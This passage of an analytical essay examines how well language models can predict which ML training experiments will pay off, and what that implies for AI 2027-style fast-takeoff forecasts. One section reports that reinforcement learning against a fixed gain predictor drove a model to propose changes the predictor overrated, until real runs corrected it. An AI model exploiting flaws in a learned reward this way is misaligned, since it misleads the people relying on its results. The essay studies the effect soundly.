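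Records from other environments are a harder test of whether experience carries over. To test Opus 5 on each of the five environments that train ordinary language models from scratch, Wang and colleagues gave it 244 records from the other four. They removed any record that was nearly the same as an idea it had to judge. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. It rose in all five environments, although in two the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero.

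### Choosing three ideas out of sixteen

A team usually cares about finding the few best ideas rather than ranking the whole list. Wang and colleagues therefore drew random pools of 16 ideas, had each predictor choose three, and measured its regret, the difference between the best gain in the pool and the best gain among its three choices. Giving Opus 5 records from the same environment cut its regret by 58% on average, and records from other environments cut it by 52%. In the coding environment, regret was 4.2 percentage points of accuracy for random choice, 2.2 for Opus 5 without records, and 0.8 for Opus 5 with records.

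These percentages make the records look more important than they were. The five pretraining environments are scored in bits per byte (BPB), the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Average regret in these environments was 0.0111 BPB for random choice, 0.0025 for Opus 5 without records and 0.0012 with them. Opus 5 therefore avoided 77% of the regret of random choice without records and 89% with them.

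Opus 5's prior knowledge also came from experiments, since its training text includes papers and code in which other people report what worked. The study therefore measures the value of extra records and can't show how good an AI's taste would be if it had never learned from experiments.

Small differences in regret are also hard to interpret. Each environment in the cross-environment test had only 71 ideas to choose from, so the best idea in a pool was one of the same ten about 94% of the time. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the predictor happened to rank those ten. The standard deviation across repeated runs of an unchanged recipe was 0.003 to 0.006 BPB, so a team could hardly notice a missed gain of 0.0012 BPB.

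A longer test came closer to a real research project. In each of eight rounds, the predictor received 16 new ideas, chose three to run, and saw the results before the next round, for 24 runs in total. Starting with 244 records from the same environment made the best gain 15.8% larger than starting with none, and starting with 244 records from other environments made it 11.6% larger. These are averages over only five repetitions. The advantage may be modest because the predictor that started with no records learned from its own runs.

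Based on the average for experiments in the same environment, the 244 records from that environment took about 4,400 GPU-hours to produce, ten times as many as the 24 new runs. No laboratory would run 244 experiments just to get 16% more out of the next 24, so the records are worth having only if the laboratory produced them for another purpose or can reuse them in many later projects. The 11.6% result is more encouraging because it suggests that a laboratory's old projects can improve its choices in a new one. Wang and colleagues estimate that the predictions themselves cost about $6.30 for 16 ideas, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment.

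### Better records or a better model

Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in the smaller OLMo 3 environment. The models' rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. The weakest model with records, Mistral-Large-3, did slightly better than the strongest model without them, Opus 5.

Extra reasoning helped much less than adding records. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Reasoning had helped more in the forecasting test by Bansal and colleagues, where the models could read the whole program. A model can work out some consequences of a change from code, but it needs records to know how a particular recipe responded in past experiments.

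Records are unusually useful in this environment, however. The nearest-neighbor rule scored 0.78 there, higher than every language model without records and higher than Mistral-Large-3 with them. When the records came from other environments, the rule averaged 0.36, while Opus 5 scored 0.63 without any records. Records can make up for a weak model when they cover very similar experiments, but using them in a new setting requires a model that can account for the differences.

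### When similar experiments mislead

The clearest example is the variant of the Muon optimizer that failed in Nanochat, which already used Muon. The nearest-neighbor rule predicted an improvement of 0.018 BPB because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The change made the model 0.036 BPB worse, about six times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Opus 5 had predicted, without seeing any records, that the change would make the model 0.035 BPB worse.

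Switching to a Muon-type optimizer is a different experiment when the recipe already has one, even if the description looks the same. A researcher who had only learned that "Muon helps" would make the same mistake as the simple rule. Across all the Nanochat ideas, the rule's rank correlation was −0.17, so using records from elsewhere this way was slightly worse than ranking the ideas at random. The same records raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.71, though its errors in the size of the gains barely shrank.

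Lin and colleagues found that a predictor with records of past experiments could make the same distinction. It predicted that a Muon-type optimizer would help OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models but hurt Nanochat models. In real runs, the change improved 93% of the OLMo 3 proposals that used it and all of those for Qwen3, but made the Nanochat models worse by 0.044 BPB on average.

### Training a model on predicted gains

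Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to propose better experiments. This task involves thinking of ideas as well as ranking them, so it covers more of research taste than most tests do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol read a list of real experiments and predicted the gain from each new proposal. Reinforcement learning then made Qwen more likely to write proposals with high predicted gains. A third model turned the chosen proposals into code for the real runs.

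The predictor's records initially covered 100 real runs. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps, the researchers ran a batch of the proposals that the predictor then rated highest and added the results to its records, bringing the total to 200 runs. Qwen learned from about 25,000 predicted gains, from 12 batches of 256 research situations with eight proposals for each situation.

They then tested the trained model by running four of its proposals in each of 60 situations involving ordinary language models. The table shows the average gain for each way of producing proposals and the share of proposals that made the language model worse.

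| Source of proposals | Average gain (thousandths of a BPB) | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen with 300 records in the prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in the prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen, trained on predicted gains | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained model also had the highest average gain on diffusion models. It cost about $56,000, including reinforcement learning, compared with $60,000 just to produce the 300 records for the prompts.

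When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate the 300 recorded proposals, its average gain fell to −12.2, and it fell further, to −23.0, when they used only the 114 proposals that had succeeded. This fits the Muon example, because a change that worked in one setting may do harm in another.

The size of the overall gain depends a lot on the Qwen3 models. The trained model gained 67.6 thousandths on them but lost 1.9 on Nanochat, where no method gained much. Without the Qwen3 results, its average gain was 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. The 60 situations came from only seven tasks, so the results are not fully independent. But the skill carried over to unfamiliar models. When Lin and colleagues repeated the training without any Qwen3 records or tasks, the model still gained 53.7 thousandths on Qwen3, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records.

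### Why a fixed predictor goes wrong

When Lin and colleagues left the predictor's original 100 records unchanged, its pairwise accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, because training had shifted the proposals towards those the predictor overrated.

The proposal with the highest predicted gain tends to be overestimated. Suppose that real gains and prediction errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of eight proposals will have a prediction about 2 above average, of which about 1 is real gain and 1 is error. Picking it is still a good decision, but reinforcement learning also makes the model write more proposals like it. If the error comes from misjudging a particular kind of change, training will keep rewarding the model for that change.

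This happened with a change to the number of tokens Nanochat processes per weight update. The original records contained no example of this change. On the reward scale, the predictor predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25, but the real result was about −1.46. The change appeared in about 30% of the model's Nanochat training proposals at first and in 79% by step 64.

Accuracy can fall below 50% in this way even though the predictor never changes. Suppose it is right on 75% of ordinary pairs, but on only 10% of pairs that contain an overrated change and a better one. If these harder pairs make up 5% of the total, its overall accuracy is 72%. If training raises their share to 58%, its accuracy drops to 37%.

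Regularly running real experiments kept the predictor's accuracy between 61% and 69%. After step 16, Lin and colleagues ran seven Nanochat proposals containing the overrated change, and five of them made the model worse. With these results in its records, the predictor estimated a loss of 1.66, and by step 64 the change appeared in only 8% of proposals. To check that the new records were responsible, they tested the predictor on identical proposals with the old and the new records. At step 128, it scored 44% with the old records and 61% with the new ones.

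The choice of runs mattered as much as their number. When Lin and colleagues picked runs at random, the average gain was 10.8 thousandths, compared with 17.1 when they picked the highest-rated proposals. The first random batch happened to include no proposal with the overrated Nanochat change, so the predictor kept rewarding that change until the second batch, after step 40. The proposals took longer to adjust, and the share of Nanochat training proposals with the change peaked at 80% at step 48. The first random batch did include an OLMo 3 change that happened to help on one training task. The predictor generalized from that one result, and the change ended up in more than half of the proposals for new OLMo 3 tasks, where it made results worse on average.

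The collapse may depend on how few records the predictor started with. Another version had 200 fixed records, as many as the updated predictor had by the end, and still achieved an average gain of 14.8 thousandths. Lin and colleagues did not report how this version's accuracy changed over time, so a larger set of records might only delay the decline.

Yang and colleagues analyzed the same problem mathematically when they trained agents on predicted competition scores. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how smoothly the score responds to training,

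gap to the best possible score ≤ ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²),

where T is the number of training steps, B is the largest systematic error in the predictions and σ measures their random error. The first term, ε(T), shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the term with B² does not. If systematic errors remain, more training can't guarantee the best possible score. With regular real runs to correct the predictions, the term is divided by 1 + T/T₀, where T₀ is a constant, so it eventually disappears.

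This limit applies to the worst case, so an agent might still do well with a biased predictor. But in the paper's experiments, mixing real scores with uncorrected predictions gave worse results than training on real runs alone in all four comparisons. Using the real scores to correct systematic errors in the predictions helped more than giving extra weight to the more reliable scores.

### Two ways to read the results

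One reading is that judgment can't replace experiments for long. The predictor with fixed records eventually predicted less accurately than chance, and even the updated one needed new runs. On this view, taste is accumulated experience that goes out of date as research moves on.

A toy model shows what this could mean for a fast takeoff. Suppose each experiment adds an amount *a* to a laboratory's taste, T, and each unit of progress makes a share δ of that taste obsolete. If taste multiplies the whole research process, as in the AI Futures Model, each experiment produces T units of progress and makes δT² of taste obsolete. Taste stops growing when the two effects balance:

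a = δT², so T = √(a/δ).

The level at which taste settles doesn't depend on the number of experiments. More compute would speed up progress at any given level of taste, but the extra results would also make old lessons obsolete sooner. To double its taste, the laboratory would have to learn four times as much from each experiment or find lessons that last four times as long. A more capable AI might do both, so the model doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, but it does imply that taste can't keep growing through experience alone.

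The more optimistic reading is that a little experience can support many predictions. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 200 real runs supported about 25,000 predictions, or more than 120 per run. They estimated that real rewards would cost more than $16 million if every run trained a 486-million-parameter model, but most of their own runs were cheaper. At the average cost of their 200 runs, running all 25,000 proposals would have cost about $4.8 million, compared with $40,000 for the real runs and predictions they used.

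But a prediction that ranks pairs correctly 61% of the time is worth much less than a result. Nobody trained the same model on 25,000 real results, so we don't know how much better it would have become. Yang and colleagues made that kind of comparison in their competitions, and a mixture of predictions and real runs did at least as well as real runs alone. However, those runs were short and the tasks stayed the same.

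The two readings are compatible, since experiments are still necessary but a laboratory may need far fewer of them for each idea it considers. How many fewer depends on how long each result remains useful. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the original 100 records were no better than guessing on new proposals by step 64. Wang and colleagues got gains from records of other environments even though the recipes were different, which suggests that some lessons last longer.

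### Whether lessons from small models hold for large ones

The models in these experiments were tiny by the standards of leading laboratories. The ordinary language models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had roughly 100 to 270 million parameters, and the largest model in Lin and colleagues' final tests had 486 million.

Studies of larger models suggest that big effects often carry over from smaller ones, while the ranking of small improvements may not. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two improved accuracy on a set of 12 tests by clearly more than chance. They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Nine completed training, and each helped or hurt as it had at the smaller size.

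But the seven promising changes ranked differently at the two sizes, with a rank correlation of −0.27. With so few changes, the 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.6, and most of the gains were small enough to be partly luck. More worryingly, one of the two clear winners at the smaller size failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. It might have trained with better settings, since Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every change.

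They also found that prediction error, the usual measure of success, can mislead. One change raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4% but reduced its accuracy on the 12 tests by 16 percentage points. Most of the records in the two October studies use measures of prediction error, so a predictor trained on them could miss a failure like this.

Improvements can also fade as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers and found that the best group, which includes Muon, trained a 100-million-parameter model 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model only 1.1 times as fast. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the gains from the same kind of optimizer hold up if researchers adjust the settings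 properly as the model grows. If that is right, some improvements seem to fade only because researchers did not tune the larger run properly.

The design of the small run can make a similar difference. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to compare how small and large models rank different mixtures of training data. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates (the step size for each update) and above 0.92 with much smaller ones. A laboratory could therefore get more useful records from the same compute by changing how it runs its small tests.

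However, even a modest increase in model size can reverse a result. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions worked better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million.

Small improvements found on one model can also add up on a somewhat larger one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days, and it found 20 changes that made training faster. Applied together to a larger but still fairly small model, they produced an 11% speedup in training, according to Fortune (2026). At least some of the changes therefore carried over, but the combined result doesn't show which ones.

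Small experiments can't settle whether their lessons hold at full size, however many are run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point about all small-scale tests of large models and says researchers have to check by running larger experiments. It also notes that a model's prediction error usually changes smoothly with size, while some abilities appear more suddenly and are therefore riskier to predict.

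A laboratory could add the results of its larger runs to a predictor's records, and the predictor might learn which kinds of small gains tend to last. The laboratory would have few such records because larger runs are expensive, but the coding experiments suggest that even a few dozen can help. Neither October study tested whether records from small models improve predictions for much larger ones.

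## How many experiments the measured accuracy could save

AI 2027 describes better taste as needing fewer experiments, so a researcher with ten times the taste needs a tenth as many. Prediction studies instead report correlations and percentages. To compare the two, we need to know how many experiments a prediction of a given accuracy can replace. The calculations below are original illustrations, not published estimates, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

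### Picking one idea out of a hundred

Suppose a team has 100 ideas and enough compute to test one. The ideas' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team that knew those values would pick the best idea, which is worth 2.51 on average.

Now suppose the team only has a predictor whose scores have a correlation of r with the true values. Each idea's value is then

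value = r × score + √(1 − r²) × luck,

where luck is everything the predictor can't foresee. Score and luck are independent, and both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let E(n) be the expected value of the best of n ideas. The highest of n scores also averages E(n), while luck averages zero, so the top-ranked idea is worth r × E(n) on average. Bansal and colleagues state the same rule in terms of R²: the top-ranked idea achieves √R² of the best idea's gain.

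We can convert this into experiments by counting how many random ideas the team would have to run to find one as good. With r = 0.7, the top-ranked idea is worth 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76, and the best of 16 random ideas is worth 1.77. Running the top-ranked idea is therefore about as good as running 16 random ideas and keeping the best.

| Correlation r | Average value of the top-ranked idea | Random runs needed to match it |
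|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.76 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 51 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 100 |

If human researchers had a correlation of 0.3 and an AI had 0.7, the AI would have about a sixfold advantage (16 ÷ 2.7).

Lifland has used the same unit. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that Lifland coded a takeoff model with an actual pool of experiments in early 2024. *Pseudocode for the model*, which fits that description, has a pool of 10,000 experiments. A team with taste T draws T of them at random and runs the one with the highest ratio of efficiency gain to working time. By this measure, a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 that chooses among 100 ideas has a taste of about 16.

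The advantage grows with the number of ideas. For large n, E(n) is roughly √(2 ln n). If the top-ranked of n ideas matches the best of m random ones, then r√(2 ln n) ≈ √(2 ln m), which gives

m ≈ n^(r²).

This rule shows how the number of runs grows, but it is rough. For 100 ideas and r = 0.7, it gives about 10 runs instead of 16. An exact calculation for 10,000 ideas gives about 170 random runs at r = 0.7 and 5 at r = 0.3, so the AI's advantage rises from sixfold to about 35-fold. Being able to write and read thousands of ideas makes good judgment more valuable.

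The advantage shrinks when the team can run many of its ideas. If it runs the top 20 of its 100 ideas, the best result matches the best of roughly 85 random runs at r = 0.7 and 46 at r = 0.3. The AI's advantage is then less than twofold, because even a mediocre ranking usually gets some very good ideas into the top 20.

### Converting pairwise accuracy

Many studies report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. If values and scores both follow bell curves, the chance that the better of two random ideas also has the higher score is

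p = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π,

so r = sin(π(p − 0.5)). An accuracy of 77% corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, and 60% corresponds to 0.31. A similar formula converts rank correlations. The next table applies these conversions to earlier results, assuming a pool of 100 ideas.

| Predictor | Reported score | Correlation r | Random runs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' system, published ideas | 77% | 0.75 | 21 |
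| Wen and colleagues' system, unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 0.41 | 4 |
| Best human expert in each topic | 60% | 0.31 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, competition programs | r = 0.70 | 0.70 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, no records of past runs | rank correlation 0.51 | 0.52 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5, with records | rank correlation 0.77 | 0.79 | 26 |

The small tests can establish little. In the second row, the 95% interval for the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system on unpublished ideas ranges from slightly worse than a random pick to as good as 23 random runs.

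The conversion assumes that the pairs are random, but researchers often leave out close calls. Foster and colleagues, for example, discarded near ties so that noise between runs wouldn't decide the answer. Leaving out close calls makes a test easier and the converted correlation too high. Mule and colleagues used only leaderboard pairs at least 0.8 standard deviations apart. Their best model got 80% of the pairs right, which converts to a correlation of 0.81, or 29 random runs. But it got 71% of the pairs one standard deviation apart right and about 85% of the wider ones. In the bell-curve model, both percentages imply a correlation of about 0.6, or 9 random runs. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the 71% and 85% come from a stricter scoring rule.

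The forecasts from Bansal and colleagues show that the bell curve is only an approximation. If it were exact, Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.70 would mean that the model predicted the direction of a change correctly 75% of the time. It was right 82% of the time, and the other four models were also right more often than the formula predicts, by 5 to 8 percentage points. One likely reason is that half of the ideas were meant to fail, which splits the results into two groups instead of one bell curve.

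A single correlation also may not show whether a predictor finds the best ideas or only avoids the worst. Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 choose three ideas from pools of 16. Without records, its rank correlation on the Marin models was 0.42, and its choices had 93% less regret than random choices. On Nanochat, its rank correlation was higher, at 0.57, but its choices had only 40% less regret. So a laboratory should test a predictor on its top choices before relying on the table.

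### A tenfold gain

AI 2027 describes a superintelligent AI researcher with ten times the taste of the best human. Whether better predictions could produce that advantage depends on how well the best people already predict. With 100 ideas and one run, an AI would need a correlation of 0.79 between its predictions and the results to be ten times better than people with 0.3, and 0.92 to be ten times better than people with 0.5. If the best people already had 0.7, even perfect prediction would be only about six times better (100 ÷ 16).

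Nobody has measured this correlation for the best researchers at a leading laboratory, so 0.3 is a guess, and the sixfold advantage depends on it. Experts did about as well as chance when they compared published ideas, but researchers probably predict better when they know the code and recent results.

"Ten times" is also ambiguous. So far, it has meant needing a tenth of the runs. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also say that choosing experiments N times more valuable multiplies progress by N, and the AI Futures Project's later model likewise treats taste as the value gained per experiment. These quantities differ because the best of 16 random runs is not 16 times as valuable as a typical run.

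The AI's advantage is much smaller when measured by value. Its top-ranked idea is worth 1.76 on average, compared with 0.75 for the human team's, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio falls to 2.0 if both teams discard harmful changes, because this helps the worse predictor more. The ratio is larger when good ideas are rare. The next table again assumes that each team has 100 ideas and one run, and discards harmful changes.

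| Share of ideas that help | Value per run, r = 0.7 compared with 0.3 | Value per run, perfect prediction compared with 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.9 times |
| 16% | 3.0 times | 5.5 times |
| 2% | 4.6 times | 12 times |

On this measure, a tenfold gain requires both near-perfect prediction and a list of ideas that almost all fail. A laboratory that has already found the easy improvements could have such a list.

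Gains are also hard to repeat under the value measure. AI 2027 takes a 3.25-fold gap between the median and the best researcher from a survey, then multiplies by it twice more. If the gap came only from ranking, and the average idea had no effect, a correlation of 0.7 for the best researcher would imply about 0.22 for the median. Another 3.25-fold gain would require the best researcher's correlation to rise to 2.3, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. If taste does keep improving by this factor, something other than ranking must cause the later gains.

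### A thousandfold gain

Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI at the limits of intelligence would gain at least a factor of 1,000 from experiment selection. If each run is chosen from 100 ideas, ranking alone can't produce that gain, because even a perfect predictor can replace at most 100 random runs with one.

A thousandfold saving becomes possible in principle if each run is chosen from more ideas. A predictor with a correlation of 0.7 would need to choose from about 320,000 ideas for one run to match the best of 1,000 random runs. For its choice to be worth a thousand times as many random runs as the choice of people with a correlation of 0.3 who ranked the same list, the list would need about 50 million ideas, or about 4,500 if the predictor were perfect.

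At the price Wang and colleagues report, about $6.30 for 16 predictions, screening 320,000 ideas would cost $126,000. Their typical experiment cost about $126, so the screening would cost as much as the 1,000 runs it replaced. It would save money if the runs were much more expensive or the predictions were cheaper. Screening 100 ideas costs about $39, less than a third of the cost of one run.

The larger numbers also depend on the bell curve and the correlation holding for ideas that are one in a million. No study has tested predictions on ideas that rare.

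### If ideas don't follow a bell curve

A few ideas, such as the Transformer, may be worth far more than a bell curve would predict. *Pseudocode for the model* draws the value of each experiment from a lognormal distribution, in which every standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor. If that factor is 2.7, the top-ranked of 100 ideas is worth as much as the best of about 22 random runs at r = 0.7, and the best of about 3.5 at r = 0.3. The higher accuracy still has about a sixfold advantage in runs and a 2.3-fold advantage in value. If the factor is 7.4, the advantage in value rises to about fourfold.

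This helps AI 2027's case only if predictors can recognize exceptional ideas as reliably as ordinary ones. They may be worse at recognizing exceptional ideas, because a breakthrough often has few precedents. Kokotajlo and Lifland see large differences in taste between researchers, but those differences don't show how much the value of ideas varies.

**Noise between repeated runs** limits any predictor's correlation with measured results. If 10% of the variance in results is noise, even a perfect predictor of an idea's true value would have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95, with the measured results. Opus 5.5's correlation of 0.70 with the measured results would then imply a correlation of 0.74 with the ideas' true values.

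Noise also makes real runs less useful, because a team that runs many ideas and keeps the highest scorer will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck. When both effects are included, the top-ranked idea matches the highest scorer from about 24 noisy random runs instead of 16, so ignoring noise understates how much a predictor can save.

### When the ideas are too alike

If a list of 100 ideas consists of ten ideas with nine near copies of each, the team is choosing from only ten alternatives. At r = 0.7, the top-ranked idea would then do about as well, on average, as the best of 4 randomly chosen ideas, instead of the best of 16. This could easily happen with AI-written ideas. When Si and colleagues trained an idea generator on real results, nearly every idea in its final batch was one of two simple changes.

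Foster and colleagues built an agent that chose among 15 candidates at each step of a real search, so its results provide a check on the whole calculation. When leading models compared recorded candidates by reading alone, they were right 65% to 67% of the time. By that calculation, this accuracy should make one screened run worth about three random ones, but the agent reached the unguided agent's final score only 1.6 times faster.

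Several things could explain the gap. The judge in the search was a weaker model than the ones that achieved those accuracies. The 15 candidates were all new versions of the same program, so they had a lot in common. An agent that finds improvements sooner also runs out of easy ones sooner, which the formula ignores. Good choices still mattered, since attempts whose picks exceeded the average candidate by more tended to have higher final scores (a correlation of 0.55).

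### Better ideas instead of better ranking

So far, the AI has only ranked ideas that already exist. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research taste, compares ranking ideas to the work of a food critic and generating them to the work of a chef. Generating better ideas improves the whole list, which ranking can't do because it can only pick the best idea already there.

In the test by Bansal and colleagues, 88% of the improvements Claude Fable 5.1 proposed raised the score, compared with 52% of Kimi K3's. If the effects of both models' ideas on the score follow bell curves with the same spread, Fable's ideas are about 1.1 standard deviations better on average. One random idea from Fable would then be as good, on average, as the best of about five from Kimi.

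Better ideas and better ranking reinforce each other. From 100 of Kimi's ideas, a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 picks one that is 1.76 standard deviations above their average, which would take 16 random runs of Kimi's ideas to match. With Fable's ideas, it picks one at about 2.9 on the same scale, which would take about 300. The number of runs rises so much because each further improvement in the best result takes many more random runs than the last.

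This is probably the most plausible way to reach the very large factors in AI 2027, but the evidence is thin. A model can get a high success rate by proposing small, safe changes. The prompt required at least one safe idea and one ambitious one in each batch but didn't control how ambitious the rest were. The programs being improved were also mediocre, and Fable's lead might be much smaller on a recipe that experts had already refined.

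### The value of information

A laboratory runs experiments to learn something, so the idea with the highest predicted gain isn't always the best one to run. If the team is certain that a change will help, it would learn nothing from a test and can adopt the change without one. The **value of information** from an experiment is how much seeing the result improves the team's decisions on average. *You can't skip exploration* describes research taste as a learned feel for this value.

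Suppose one idea has a predicted gain of 0.3, with a typical error of 0.2, and another has a predicted gain of 0 with a typical error of 1. The team can run only one of them, and will keep the change only if it helps. If predicted gains are right on average and errors follow a bell curve, the average benefit of running an idea with predicted gain μ and typical error s is

μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. This gives 0.31 for the first idea and 0.40 for the second. The second is the better experiment even though its predicted gain is zero, because the team can ignore a bad result and keep a very good one.

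The choice also depends on whether the team is willing to adopt changes without testing them. With Opus 5.5's typical error of about 0.71 standard deviations, running an idea with a predicted gain of 1 adds only 0.03 if the team would have adopted it anyway, compared with 0.28 for an idea with a predicted gain of 0. A team that trusted the predictor would therefore adopt the likely winners untested and use its compute on the doubtful cases. A team that tests every change before adopting it would still run the likely winner, because that would gain it 1.03 on average.

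Some runs are valuable because they improve later decisions. A large test of one optimizer might show whether small-scale gains usually hold at larger scale, which would change the ranking of every other experiment on the list. Wang and colleagues leave open how an AI should balance immediate gains against knowledge that helps it choose later experiments.

None of the correlations in the table measure the ability to design informative experiments. An AI with only average skill at predicting gains could still save many experiments if it were very good at designing informative ones. An AI that predicts gains well could also waste much of that advantage by always running the idea with the highest predicted gain.

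### What the fast and slow forecasts have to assume

AI 2027's large factors are easiest to reach if people predict poorly, AI systems can screen thousands of distinct ideas, and their own ideas are better than people's. Suppose people's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with results and they consider 100 ideas per run, while an AI's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 and it considers 10,000 ideas that are half a standard deviation better on average. The AI's top choice is then about as good as the best result from 3,500 random runs of the human ideas, which gives it about a 1,300-fold advantage over people's top choice.

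Slower forecasts fit better if people already choose well and the ideas are mostly variations on a few themes. For example, if people have a correlation of 0.5, the AI has 0.55, and the list contains only ten distinct ideas, the AI's advantage is just 1.1-fold. Opus 5.5 scored 0.70, but recognizing the ideas that were meant to fail probably raised its score, so an AI correlation of 0.55 is plausible.

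Whether we count runs or value matters as much as any of these numbers. In the example with the 1,300-fold advantage in runs, the AI's top choice is worth only about five times as much as the human team's. If progress depends on the total value of the improvements a laboratory finds, as it does in the AI Futures Project's model, the fivefold figure is the relevant one unless good ideas are very rare or a few are worth far more than the rest.

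This also limits the taste-only singularity, which under that model's median settings requires taste to improve by more than 24% with each doubling of software efficiency. In the basic bell-curve case, an AI that already has a correlation of 0.7 can gain at most another 43% from better ranking (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), which is enough for fewer than two doublings. To continue beyond that, the AI would have to produce better ideas, consider many more of them or learn more from each run.

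Progress could be rapid even if taste adds only a small gain. In most simulations of METR's simpler model, which leaves out superhuman taste, AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035.
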